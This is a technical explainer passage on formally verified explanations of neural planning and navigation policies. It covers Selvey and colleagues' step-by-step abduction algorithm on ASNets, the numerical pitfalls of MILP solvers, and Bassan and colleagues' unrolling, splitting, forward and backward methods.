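1. Give s the same value as t for every variable that a₁ doesn't set.
2. For every variable that a₁ does set, use the value in z₁ if there is one, and any value otherwise.

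The state s completes z₁, so it satisfies the preconditions of a₁ and the policy returns a₁ there. Taking a₁ restores any values of t that the construction changed, so the resulting state is t. Since z explains the sequence, the policy must return a₂ in t. Repeating the construction traces a completion of any later zᵢ back to a completion of z.

The states that the policy can reach are therefore exactly the completions of the progressed partial state. This would be false if the partial state before an action could omit the action's preconditions. For example, Yvette can withdraw cash only at the machine, so she is still there afterwards. If the partial state before the withdrawal omitted her location, the one after it would omit it too. Its completions would then include Yvette at home with cash, a state she can't reach by withdrawing money.

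### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the paper is the deletion algorithm with this step-by-step test in place of a single entailment check. It keeps one partial state for every step, and each of them starts as the full state on the trajectory. For each variable x, it then does the following:

1. Remove x from the partial state at step 1 and check that this partial state still explains the first action.
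2. If the check fails, put x back at every step where it was missing, and move on to the next variable.
3. If the check passes and the action sets x, drop x from the explanation for good and move on to the next variable.
4. If the check passes and the action doesn't set x, repeat the test at the next step. If there are no more steps, drop x for good.

The early stop in the third instruction is safe because an action that sets x gives it the same value whatever it was before. Dropping x from the start therefore changes none of the later partial states, which have already passed their checks. Suppose Yvette's state also records her satnav's destination, and driving to the cash machine resets it. Her policy does not depend on the satnav, so the first check passes, and the algorithm can drop the initial setting without checking the other four steps.

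With n steps and m variables, the algorithm makes at most n × m solver calls, the same number as explaining the n decisions separately with the ordinary deletion algorithm. One pass through the variables is enough to make the explanation minimal, for the same reason as with classifiers.

For Yvette's five original variables, the run looks like this:

| Value tested | What the solver finds | Solver calls | Result |
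|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | All five actions stay the same on any day | 5 | Dropped |
| Sunny | Step 1 passes, but in the rain she buys a pass at step 2 | 2 | Kept |
| No cash | With cash, she wouldn't go to the machine | 1 | Kept |
| No pass | With a pass, she wouldn't go to the machine | 1 | Kept |
| At home | If she were already at the machine, she would withdraw cash first | 1 | Kept |

The algorithm makes 10 calls in total, out of a maximum of 5 × 5 = 25. The day takes the most calls because it is irrelevant and no action changes it, so the algorithm must test it at every step. A variable that affects an early action needs fewer calls, because the first failure ends its test.

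One could instead find a minimal explanation for each action separately and trace them all back to the start. This avoids the contradiction over Yvette's cash, but the result may not be minimal. Suppose either x or y is enough to guarantee the first action, only y guarantees the second, and neither action changes x or y. A program that picks x for the first action and y for the second returns both, although y alone is enough for the whole sequence. Algorithm 1 avoids this by testing each variable against the whole sequence before keeping or dropping it.

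Algorithm 1 finds only one minimal explanation. Selvey and colleagues think that finding all of them, or a smallest one, will probably need a different decomposition. In principle, though, Theorem 1 is already enough to run the hitting-set algorithm. It replaces each entailment check with at most n smaller ones, and if one fails, the construction in the proof traces the counterexample back to a starting state. The difficulty is the number of candidates, as it is when explaining a single decision.

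### What an unexpected variable tells a user

A minimal explanation contains nothing unnecessary, so "sunny" must affect Yvette's plan. Selvey and colleagues argue that users should question the policy if a minimal explanation includes an apparently irrelevant variable. Such a variable would mean little in a larger explanation, such as the complete starting state, which also includes the day of the week.

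The explanation doesn't show how the variable matters. Under the four rules, Yvette drives to the cash machine even in the rain, and only then buys a pass online, which she could have done at home. So the rules don't match Selvey and colleagues' suggestion that "sunny" might mean the network has learnt to avoid a trip to the machine in the rain, though that would be a reasonable preference. A user could discover what Yvette does in the rain from the failed check, which shows that the second step changes and gives a rainy state as a counterexample. An explanation tool would therefore be more useful if it showed the failed check along with the variable.

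Changing any one of the four values in Yvette's explanation can alone change the plan, so every explanation of the trip must include all four. Therefore, {sunny, no cash, no pass, at home} is the only minimal explanation.

As with a single loan decision, a variable missing from the explanation may still matter in other cases. If Yvette already had a pass, she would drive straight to the gate in any weather, so the explanation would not mention the weather, even though the policy would still have the same odd rule about rain. One explanation therefore can't rule out that a policy gives different advice depending on a person's gender or race, which was one of the worries that motivated the paper.

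### Effects that depend on the state

All these results depend on someone supplying the planning model, which lists each action's preconditions and effects. Selvey and colleagues mention planning models learnt as neural networks as future work. The theorem also requires every effect to be unconditional, so that an action sets the same values wherever it is applicable.

Suppose a robot keeps a log of whether a lamp is on. Let p be true if the lamp is on, and q be true if the log records it as on. The action "update the log" copies p into q, so its effect on q depends on p. The robot's policy is to update the log if it hasn't done so yet. After that, it returns to its dock if p and q agree, and raises an alarm if they differ.

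Suppose the robot hasn't updated the log, the lamp is on and the log records it as off. The robot updates the log and returns to its dock. It would do the same from any state in which it hasn't updated the log, because the log always matches the lamp after the update. The only minimal explanation is therefore {not updated}.

Theorem 1 isn't enough to confirm this. Starting from {not updated}, the robot can reach two combinations of p and q, both true or both false. A partial state can fix each of p and q or leave it open, but it can't require them to be equal. The only partial state that covers both combinations is {updated}, which leaves p and q open, so its completions also include the two states in which p and q differ. The policy raises an alarm in those states, so the check fails even though the robot could never reach them.

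Researchers in conformant planning, where a plan has to work from every possible starting state, face the same problem. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, describe an approximation that records each variable as true, false or unknown. Every plan it accepts works, but it misses some working plans because it discards links between unknown values. Babaian and Schmolze, in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, prove that in their planning language, which has no conditional effects, a single updated description captures the possible states exactly. In their small example of a conditional effect, an action that makes p true if it was false always leaves p true, but the approximation can't establish this when p is unknown because it doesn't consider the two cases separately.

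One could use this approximation to explain plans with conditional effects. If every partial state passed its check, the guarantee would still hold, because the completions include all the states that the policy can reach, but the explanation might no longer be minimal. In the lamp example, dropping p leaves q unknown after the update, so the check fails and the algorithm keeps p. It can drop the initial value of q, because p determines q's new value. The result is {not updated, lamp on}, which contains an unnecessary value. The algorithm would also have to recompute the later partial states for every test, since dropping one variable can now make another unknown.

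Another option is to split the action in two: "record the lamp as on", with the precondition that it is on, and "record the lamp as off", with the precondition that it is off. These actions have unconditional effects, so the theorem applies. But splitting changes the question, because the plan now specifies which entry the robot makes. The lamp's state is a precondition of that entry, so the explanation has to include it. Splitting also becomes impractical if an action has many conditional effects, since ten independent yes-or-no conditions would turn one action into 1,024.

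Palacios and Geffner keep the lost links by recording statements such as "if p was true at the start, q is true now". The number of statements can grow exponentially with what they call the problem's conformant width, but this width is bounded for most of their benchmarks. A similar record might allow plans with conditional effects to be explained step by step, although each check of the policy would then have to account for the links. The naive algorithm already handles such effects because it keeps a full set of variables for every step, so it never has to summarise the reachable states in a partial state.

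### Constraints on the possible states

Yu and colleagues showed that knowing which inputs are possible can shorten the explanation of a single decision, and that the deletion algorithm still returns a minimal explanation when it uses this knowledge. Selvey and colleagues note that for sequences, the naive algorithm still returns a minimal explanation, but Algorithm 1 is not guaranteed to.

The lamp and the log show why. Suppose now that p and q always agree while the building is locked but may differ once it is open. The robot unlocks the building if it is locked. It then returns to its dock if p and q agree, and raises an alarm otherwise. It starts in the locked building with the lamp on and the log correct, so it unlocks the building and returns to its dock.

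Under the constraint, {locked} explains both actions, because p and q agree before the robot unlocks the building and unlocking changes neither. But progressing {locked} gives {unlocked}, and the constraint allows p and q to differ in an unlocked building, so the check for the second action fails. Algorithm 1 must keep p because the log could be wrong if the lamp's state were left unspecified, and it must keep q for the same reason. It therefore returns all three values of the starting state instead of {locked} alone.

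The action in this example is unconditional. The link between p and q comes from a constraint that holds before the action but not after it. A constraint can also imply a precondition that the explanation doesn't contain, which removes the key step in the proof. Algorithm 1 still returns a valid explanation as long as the actions never lead to an impossible state, but the explanation may contain values that a user doesn't need.

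### Random effects and random policies

If an action has a random effect, the same starting state may lead to different sequences of actions. Suppose the weather can change while Yvette drives, so that it is randomly sunny or rainy when she reaches the cash machine, whatever it was when she left. She then sometimes withdraws cash and sometimes buys a pass. Even the complete starting state does not guarantee one sequence, so the definition gives no explanation.

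Selvey and colleagues propose instead explaining a finite tree of actions, with a branch for every outcome that has a non-zero probability. An explanation would have to guarantee the right action on every branch. In this example, the explanation doesn't need the initial weather because both outcomes overwrite it. The method would progress the partial state and run the entailment check on each branch, so the computation could grow quickly. Twenty actions with two possible outcomes each can produce more than a million branches.

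A random policy returns a probability for each action instead of one action. According to Selvey and colleagues, the check would then have to show that every completion of the partial state gives the same probabilities, which is a very strict requirement for a neural network. If the weather changed the probability of withdrawing cash from 70% to 71%, the explanation would have to include the weather, even though the change hardly affects what Yvette does. Allowing small differences would shorten the explanation, but someone would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and small differences at each step could add up over a long plan.

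## Experiments on learned planning policies

Selvey and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on Action Schema Networks (ASNets), a type of neural network for planning. Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues (2017, *Action Schema Networks*) designed ASNets to learn a single policy for all problems in a domain.

### How an ASNet works

A planning domain specifies which kinds of facts and actions exist. A problem in that domain adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks, and one kind of action is stacking block x on block y. There are six such actions with three blocks and 90 with ten. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so one built for three blocks can't take a ten-block state as input.

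An ASNet has a different size for each problem but uses the same weights for all of them. Its layers alternate between action layers and proposition layers. An action layer has one small unit, called a module, for each action, and a proposition layer has one for each proposition, a yes-or-no fact such as "b2 is on b1". Each module takes input only from related modules in the layer before. An action and a proposition are related if the proposition appears in the action's preconditions or effects. For example, the module for stacking b2 on b1 is connected to the modules for "the hand holds b2" and "b1 is clear" (nothing is on top of b1).

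Within a layer, modules for the same kind of action share weights, as do modules for the same kind of proposition, so a larger problem needs more modules but no new weights. The number of actions related to a proposition varies with the size of the problem. With three blocks, two stacking actions can cover b1, but with ten blocks, nine can. The proposition modules handle this by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of the values from actions of the same kind, so each module's input always has the same length.

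The first and last layers are action layers. In the first, each action's module receives the truth values of the related propositions, whether the goal requires each of them, and whether the action is applicable. The last layer scores every action, and the policy picks the applicable action with the highest score.

In *ASNets*, Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues (2019) trained a policy on 50 Blocksworld problems with 8 to 10 blocks. It solved all 18,300 test problems, which had 18 to 50 blocks. The policy received hints from a conventional planning heuristic. Each layer of an ASNet passes information only one step along a chain of related actions and propositions, so a shallow ASNet can't take account of distant consequences without such hints.

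### Why the policies had to be sparse

A standard ASNet has too many neurons for a MILP solver to analyse, even on small problems. Toyer and colleagues had already shrunk ASNets by adding a training penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them towards zero. They tested this on Triangle Tireworld, in which a car has to cross a road network and may get a flat tyre. The standard policy had 7,634 parameters, while the sparse one had only eight nonzero parameters. The sparse policy is simple enough for a person to read directly, and it shows that the car prefers to drive to a place that has a spare tyre and is next to another place with one. They suggested that this kind of simplification might also make it easier to turn a policy into solver constraints.

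Selvey and colleagues used the same kind of training and removed modules whose weights were too small to matter. Their ASNets had three action layers and two proposition layers. They had no heuristic inputs, which come from a separate program that the constraints would also have had to represent.

### What the encoding adds

The encoding starts from the one for ReLU networks, in which a binary variable z records the sign of each neuron's total. ASNets use a different function, the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves a positive total x unchanged but turns a negative one into eˣ − 1. Selvey and colleagues split each total into a positive part t and a negative part s, of which z allows only one to be above zero. The constraints are then

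total = t − s

output = t + e⁻ˢ − 1

If the total is 3, then t = 3, s = 0 and the output is 3. If the total is −3, then t = 0, s = 3 and the output is about −0.95. The exponential is not linear, so the commercial solver Gurobi approximates the curve with short straight segments. Selvey and colleagues set the permitted error to 10⁻⁶. Further constraints make each pooled value equal to the largest of its inputs.

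The solver also has to work out which actions are applicable, because a candidate explanation leaves some facts open. Paying the toll in the driver's example requires her to be at the gate and to have cash. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the constraints for this action are

applicable ≤ at gate

applicable ≤ has cash

applicable ≥ at gate + has cash − 1

The first two rule out paying when either condition is false, and the third makes the action applicable when both are true.

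The encoding represents the choice of action with one binary variable per action and a number V. Exactly one action is chosen, it must be applicable, and its score must equal V, which is at least the score of every applicable action. To test whether a partial state explains an action, Selvey and colleagues add a constraint that this action is not chosen.

In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another, and the policy often gives the same score to picking up any of several balls. If such a tie counted as an exception, as it did for the classifiers in earlier sections, even the complete starting state would fail to explain the plan. The policy breaks ties by a fixed order of the actions, and the solver has to follow the same order. The constraints that enforce this order slow the solver down considerably, so Selvey and colleagues first run each check without them.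 If the solver finds no exception, none exists with the constraints either. They repeat the check with the constraints only if the solver returns an exception that involves a tie.

### Results in four domains

Selvey and colleagues kept four domains in which their sparse policies could solve small test problems: Blocksworld, Gripper, n-Puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle) and Parking (rearranging cars along curbs). They computed explanations only for problems that the policy solved within 150 steps. Each explanation had a time limit of three hours, or four for Gripper, on a machine with 64 processor cores.

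| Domain | Problems | Size | Solved by the policy | Solved problems explained | Plan length | Solver calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 2–10 blocks | 71% | 100% | 2–26 | 17–2,176 |
| Gripper | 15 | 1–15 balls | 100% | 93% | 3–41 | 16–1,442 |
| n-Puzzle | 11 | 2 × 2 grid | 100% | 100% | 1–6 | Not reported |
| Parking | 22 | 2 cars, 2–4 curbs | 55% | 100% | 1–6 | Not reported |

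The method explained nearly every plan it was given, but the problems were tiny. The n-Puzzle set consists of every solvable arrangement of three tiles on a 2 × 2 grid, except the solved one. Selvey and colleagues could not test larger n-Puzzle and Parking problems because the sparse policies they trained failed to solve them and the standard policies were too large for the solver. The policies that the method can explain are therefore weaker than those people would want to use. For example, the sparse Blocksworld policy failed on 29% of problems with at most ten blocks, whereas the standard one had solved thousands of problems with 50 blocks.

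The solver's checks took nearly all the computing time, and they tended to get harder as the explanation shrank. With fewer facts fixed, the solver has more states to rule out before it can confirm that no exception exists. Exceptions also become easier to find, but each time the solver finds one, the algorithm puts back the fact it was trying to remove, so the explanation never gets small enough for the checks to become easy.

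Blocksworld needed the most solver calls but scaled best, because the individual checks were quick and ties were rare. Gripper scaled worst, with longer plans and slower checks. Among the Gripper problems with up to nine balls, only those with an odd number required tie-breaking, and they took noticeably longer than problems with one ball more or fewer.

The naive algorithm, which copies the network for every step, was 5 to 10 times slower than Algorithm 1. It could explain the short plans in n-Puzzle and Parking, but not Gripper plans with more than four balls or the largest Blocksworld plans. The advantage of separate checks is therefore clearest for long plans.

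Selvey and colleagues also compared deleting variables from least to most sensitive with deleting them in the reverse order. They measured a variable's sensitivity by how close the policy came to choosing another action, at the most vulnerable step of the plan, when only that variable changed. Except in Parking, the order had only a moderate effect on explanation size and running time. It mattered much more for VeriX's images of digits. Plans probably leave less choice than images about which variables to delete, because every explanation has to include the preconditions that the plan relies on from the start.

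### What the explanations contained

Selvey and colleagues measured each explanation by the share of the network's input propositions it contained. In Gripper, this share stayed at a quarter except when there were 1, 2 or 14 balls. The explanations stated which room the robot and each ball were in.

A problem with n balls, two rooms and two grippers has 4n + 4 propositions: 2n about which room each ball is in, 2n about which gripper holds it, two about the robot's room and two about whether each gripper is free. The explanation contains n + 1 of these, which is a quarter.

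These explanations are less selective than they seem from containing a quarter of the propositions. Most propositions are false in any state, since a ball can be in only one place. With 13 balls, only 16 of the 56 propositions are true at the start, and the explanation lists 14 of them, leaving out only the fact that both grippers are free. A user learns little from such an explanation beyond the starting state itself, though this is partly due to the task, because a plan that moves every ball depends on where every ball is.

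The shares for n-Puzzle are low for a similar reason. Many of the input propositions state which squares are next to each other, and these never change, so they never appear in an explanation.

Selvey and colleagues illustrate Blocksworld with three blocks, starting with b2 on b1 and b1 on b3. The goal is to have b3 on b2, with b1 on the table. The paper gives the explanation as "b2 is clear", "b2 is on b1" and "b1 is on the table". The last of these is false in the starting state, so it is probably a misprint for "b1 is on b3". With that correction, the explanation describes the whole tower. It doesn't need to include "b3 is on the table", because the bottom block of a tower is always on the table.

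Both examples seem to rely on constraints about which states are possible. Picking up a ball requires a free gripper, and the Gripper explanations can omit this precondition only if the solver has a rule that a gripper holding no ball is free. The constraints printed in the paper don't include such a rule; they only prevent a variable from having two values at once. If the program did use additional rules, its guarantees cover only the states that obey them, and Algorithm 1 may have kept unnecessary facts, as it can whenever the possible states are restricted.

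The experiments did not involve users, and Selvey and colleagues assume that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. They computed explanations partly to expose faults in policies, but they report no case in which an explanation did so. They also did not explain any of the failed attempts in Blocksworld and Parking, which a developer might have most wanted to understand.

### When the solver breaks its own constraints

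MILP solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept solutions that slightly violate constraints. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁶ for constraints and 10⁻⁵ for how far an integer variable may be from a whole number (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*). Selvey and colleagues tightened the integer tolerance to 10⁻⁹. The solver still violated a constraint by more than 0.5 on ten problems, eight in Blocksworld and two in Parking, which Selvey and colleagues excluded from their results. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, violations can exceed the tolerances in ill-conditioned models, where tiny changes in the numbers can greatly change the answer.

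Ten problems are about a tenth of those the method explained. The cut-off is also generous, because a violation of 0.4 would have passed and the scores of two actions can easily differ by less than that.

If the solver wrongly reports an exception, the algorithm keeps an unnecessary fact, so the explanation is still valid but may not be minimal. Running the policy on the reported state can reveal this error. If the solver misses a real exception, the algorithm may delete a necessary fact, and the guarantee is then false. Excluding problems with large violations doesn't prevent this more serious error, because when the solver reports no exception, it returns no solution whose violations could be measured.

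Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) uses exact arithmetic to check the decisions of SCIP, an open-source MILP solver. SCIP made incorrect decisions on 2 of 57 ordinary problems and on 25 of 50 problems chosen for their numerical difficulty. For one of these 25, it returned a solution although none exists, and for another it reported that none exists although one does. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ removed many but not all of the false solutions.

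These error rates come from general optimisation problems, so they don't apply directly to neural networks or to Gurobi. They do suggest that most of the published explanations are probably correct, but the word "formal" implies a stronger claim than that. According to Gurobi, its solver can't provide a mathematical proof that its answer to a MILP problem is optimal.

### Exact arithmetic and checkable proofs

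One remedy is to use a solver that doesn't round. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode of SCIP that solves MILP problems exactly, with no tolerances. It is about ten times slower than the ordinary mode. Of the 350 benchmark runs that at least one version of SCIP completed within the two-hour limit, the ordinary mode completed 342 and the exact mode 161.

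SCIP can also write a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. In the small network from earlier sections, with x₁ fixed at 1, an exception would require 2x₂ ≥ 2.1. But x₂ can't exceed 1, and doubling x₂ ≤ 1 gives 2x₂ ≤ 2, a contradiction. The certificate lists the constraints and their multipliers, here 1 and 2, so the checker only has to multiply and add. If a neuron's sign is uncertain, the certificate needs a contradiction for each case.

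Marabou, the verifier VeriX uses, can produce similar proofs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents an independent checker that calculates with unlimited precision, and a formal proof of the checker's core reasoning. In tests, it accepted every proof Marabou produced. An earlier paper on the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes how the checker works through the proof's tree of cases and accepts the proof only if every node passes.

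Neither SCIP nor Marabou can certify Selvey and colleagues' policies as they stand. SCIP's exact mode accepts only linear constraints, and Marabou's proofs cover only piecewise-linear functions, which excludes the policies' exponential units. But the original ASNet design also permits ReLU, so one could avoid this problem by training policies with it instead.

The extra computation might be practical, because an explanation needs far fewer certificates than solver calls. Its guarantee depends only on the final partial states, one for each action, so a Blocksworld plan with 26 actions would need 26 certificates. The earlier checks could use ordinary arithmetic, and running the policy on the exceptions they found would confirm that every fact in the explanation is necessary. However, the final checks are likely to be among the hardest, because they leave the most facts unspecified.

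Even an exact proof applies to an idealised network that calculates with real numbers, whereas the deployed policy runs on a computer that rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a method that quickly finds inputs on which rounding makes the guarantees of two verifiers fail. A complete guarantee would also have to cover this rounding.

### Newer planning policies

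As of December 2026, no published work appears to build directly on Selvey and colleagues' paper or to compute abductive explanations for the action sequences of a newer type of planning policy.

According to *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026), graph neural networks have become a standard choice for policies that must work across a whole domain. These networks represent a state as a graph, for example with blocks as nodes and "b2 is on b1" as an edge. The network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring nodes. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that a trained network gives a well-defined output for a graph of any size, so, like an ASNet, it can be applied to problems of any size.

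Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the type of network, so explaining these policies mainly requires an entailment check for graph neural networks. Existing work provides parts of such a check. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) encodes a common type of graph neural network as a mixed-integer problem and extends SCIP to use the graph's structure to compute bounds. The encoding allows edges to appear and disappear, which a planning policy would need because if "b2 is on b1" is left open, the corresponding edge may or may not exist. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) handles changes in the values attached to nodes and edges, but leaves changes to the graph itself for future work.

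*A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) translates a class of these networks into a logic and uses it to derive complexity results for abductive explanations. Deciding whether a formula in this logic can be true is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and the worst cases may take an enormous amount of time.

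*STACHE* (2025) explains a single decision of a policy learnt by trial and error. It finds the region of states around the current one where the action stays the same, and the nearest states where it changes. This shows how stable the action is, but doesn't trace a whole plan back to conditions on the starting state.

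## Explaining the steps of a navigating robot

A planning policy works with a model that gives the result of every action, but a robot that turns right has no model of what its sensors will detect there. The same starting state can therefore lead to different sequences of actions, so a condition on that state alone may not guarantee the sequence the robot followed. Bassan and colleagues address this in their 2023 paper on reactive systems, which repeatedly observe their surroundings and respond, by allowing an explanation to include features from later steps as well.

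### Fixing features at every step

Their definition uses a transition relation T. T(s, a, s′) is true if taking action a in state s can lead to state s′, and several states s′ may be possible for the same s and a. Suppose a network N passes through the states s₁, …, sₖ and chooses the actions a₁, …, aₖ. A k-step explanation is a list of sets E₁, …, Eₖ, where Eᵢ contains features of the state at step i, such that

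∀x₁, …, xₖ : ( T(xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) for every i < k, and xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ for every i ) → N(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i

The size of the explanation is the total number of features in all the sets, so a feature that appears at two steps counts twice.

Selvey and colleagues' explanations of plans correspond to the case where every set after E₁ is empty. Such an explanation lets anyone who knows the starting state predict what the policy will do. An explanation with features from later steps is complete only once the robot has observed them. It accounts for one past run and doesn't guarantee that the robot will do the same the next time it starts from that state.

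The paper's small network from the first section illustrates the definition. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and chooses action c₁ if the third input is 1 or if the first two are both 1. For (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) it chooses c₂. Suppose the third input stays the same from step to step, while the other two can take any values. In a run from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1), the network chooses c₁ at both steps. Fixing the third input at step 1 also fixes it at step 2, so ({3}, ∅) is an explanation of both actions.

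(∅, {3}) also meets this definition, although it explains the first action by a value from the second step. Using later values can make an explanation circular. Suppose an agent on a grid moves up seven times in a row. Fixing its height at steps 1 and 8 guarantees those seven moves whatever network is in control, so the two heights don't explain why this network outputs them. A better definition would require that features from the same step or earlier guarantee each action. Bassan and colleagues don't state this requirement, but their two faster methods in effect follow it.

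### Unrolling the run or splitting it up

As with plans, the direct method is to join together one copy of the network for each step. Bassan and colleagues call this unrolling. Any algorithm that explains a single decision can then explain the whole run.

The opposite approach, splitting, explains each step separately and combines the results. In the small network, the smallest explanation of each action is {3}. Together they give ({3}, {3}), which isn't even minimal, because the first feature already determines the second.

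An advantage of splitting that the paper doesn't mention is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the transition relation, because the features at each step force that step's action however the robot reached the state. Someone who doubts the model of the robot's surroundings might therefore prefer the longer explanation.

### Working forwards

The forward method uses the transition relation but needs only one copy of the network per check:

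1. Fix every feature at every step.
2. Run the deletion algorithm on the first state, as if explaining a single decision. The features that remain form E₁.
3. Run it on the second state. Each check looks for a first state that agrees with E₁, and a second state that a₁ can lead to and that agrees with the features still fixed there, such that the network doesn't choose a₂.
4. Continue in the same way to the last step.

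A lemma justifies checking one action at a time. Suppose we drop some features at step i while every feature at later steps stays fixed. The actions before step i can't change, because the features that force them are still fixed. The later actions can't change either, because the network receives the same inputs at those steps. The solver therefore has to check only aᵢ. For the earlier steps, it needs only the constraints on where the actions can lead, not the network, because those actions are already known.

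Theorem 1 for planning also replaces one large check with a check per step, but it summarises the reachable states in a partial state, which loses links between variables. The forward method keeps these links because it gives the solver the transition constraints for all earlier steps. In the example of the robot that copies a lamp's state into a log, the solver would derive that the log and the lamp agree after the update. It could then confirm the explanation {not updated} with a single copy of the network. The same kind of check might therefore make it possible to explain plans with conditional effects exactly, without a copy of the network for every step.

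As with single decisions, the size of the explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the inputs. If it tests the small network's first two inputs before the third, it finds ({3}, ∅). If it tests the third input first, it drops that input and keeps the other two at step 1, then has to keep the third at step 2, which gives ({1, 2}, {3}), with three features instead of one.

Under the paper's definition, that longer explanation isn't minimal, since (∅, {3}) is enough. The paper's claim that the forward method always returns minimal explanations is therefore wrong as stated. The lemma also fails under this definition, because dropping the only feature in (∅, {3}) leaves the first action free to change. Both hold under the stricter definition, in which later features can't help force earlier actions. The forward method's explanations are valid under either definition.

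The method can also search for a smallest explanation. To do this, it has to combine every explanation of the first step with every possible explanation of the second, and so on, which makes the number of combinations grow quickly.

### Working backwards

The backward method finds smallest explanations through the hitting-set duality. It first finds the contrastive explanations of each single action, again with one copy of the network. Each is a set of features at step i that could change the action there, but the robot may have no way of reaching the altered state. The method therefore looks at the step before:

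- If the actual previous state can lead to the altered one, the set is a contrastive explanation of the whole run.
- If the altered state is reachable only when some features at the previous step change too, the method adds those features and repeats the test one step further back.
- If no change at the previous step makes the altered state reachable, the method discards the set.

In the small network, setting the third input to 0 at step 2 would change the second action. The actual first state can't lead to that second state, because the third input is 1 at step 1. If the third input is also 0 at step 1, the run becomes possible, and the first action is still c₁ because the first two inputs are both 1. So ({3}, {3}) is a contrastive explanation of the run. The first action has two contrastive explanations of its own, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. All three include the third input at step 1, so ({3},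 ∅) is the smallest explanation of the run.

A second lemma shows that in a minimal contrastive explanation, the steps with changed features are consecutive and end at the first action that changes. If nothing changed at one step, changes at earlier steps could not affect later ones. The method can therefore stop tracing as soon as it reaches a step that doesn't need to change.

At each step back, the method may have to try every set of features. With eight inputs there are only 256 sets, and the method skips any that contain a contrastive explanation it has already found. This search would be impossible for a robot that navigates by camera, with hundreds of pixels per image.

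### GridWorld and TurtleBot

Bassan and colleagues tested the four methods on two tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid towards a target. Its network has two layers of 8 neurons and eight inputs: two coordinates for the agent, two for the target, and four readings of how close the nearest obstacle is in each direction. The second task is based on TurtleBot, a real robot platform. The robot can turn left, turn right or go forward, and its network has two layers of 32 neurons and nine inputs: seven distance readings from a laser scanner, and the angle and distance to the target.

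All the policies were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The team recorded 100 runs for each task, with 6 to 14 steps in GridWorld and 6 to 8 for TurtleBot. They treated the first step of each run, the first two steps, and so on as separate executions, so many of the resulting 931 GridWorld and 647 TurtleBot executions overlap. The verifier was Marabou, and each execution had a time limit of three hours per step.

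The first table gives the results for minimal explanations. Splitting doesn't guarantee a minimal explanation of the whole run.

| Method | GridWorld: mean size | GridWorld: mean time (s) | GridWorld: solved (%) | TurtleBot: mean size | TurtleBot: mean time (s) | TurtleBot: solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | 33 | 304 | 98.0 | 6 | 1,084 | 91.2 |
| Splitting | 34 | 1 | 99.9 | 24 | 1 | 100 |
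| Forward | 18 | 1 | 99.7 | 6 | 764 | 97.1 |

The second table is for smallest explanations. Here, splitting joins the smallest explanations of the single steps.

| Method | GridWorld: mean size | GridWorld: mean time (s) | GridWorld: solved (%) | TurtleBot: mean size | TurtleBot: mean time (s) | TurtleBot: solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | 14 | 405 | 29.8 | 6 | 2,228 | 27.1 |
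| Splitting | 35 | 4 | 98.3 | 17 | 77 | 100 |
| Forward | 7 | 1,396 | 17.9 | 6 | 637 | 28.8 |
| Backward | 7 | 39 | 99.7 | 5 | 267 | 96.8 |

The averages cover only the executions that each method solved. This makes little difference in the first table, where every method solved more than 90%. In the second, unrolling's average of 405 seconds for GridWorld leaves out the 70% of executions that ran out of time, so comparing it with 39 seconds greatly understates unrolling's disadvantage. The share of executions solved is a better measure for that table. Among the three methods that aim for a smallest explanation of the whole run, the backward method solved by far the most executions on both tasks. Splitting solved about as many, but it does not guarantee a smallest explanation.

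The tables also suggest that smallest explanations are more worthwhile for sequences than for single decisions. In the 2019 experiments on tabular data, they were shorter by less than one feature on average. In GridWorld, the backward method's explanations averaged 7 features and the forward method's averaged 18, but the backward method took 38 seconds longer. On TurtleBot, the backward method took about a third of the forward method's time, and its explanations were slightly smaller.

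Some of the explanation sizes reported for GridWorld are hard to believe. The target never moves, so fixing its position at one step fixes it at all the others. Yet the largest "minimal" explanation from unrolling had 112 features, which is every input at every step of a 14-step run. The forward method needs to fix each of the four position inputs at most once, because the agent's moves determine their later values. Even with all 56 obstacle readings, a minimal explanation from this method could have at most 60 features, but the largest had 78.

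The reported sizes of the smallest explanations are also inconsistent. Exact methods should agree on the size of a smallest explanation, but unrolling averaged 14 features on the 30% of executions it solved, while the backward method averaged 7 on nearly all executions. The programs may have kept features when a check did not finish, or the unrolled version may have lacked some of the transition constraints. Bassan and colleagues have published their code, so someone could investigate the cause. Until then, it is uncertain whether the forward method finds smaller explanations than unrolling, at least in GridWorld. On TurtleBot, the two methods' explanations were about the same size.

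### How realistic the transitions are

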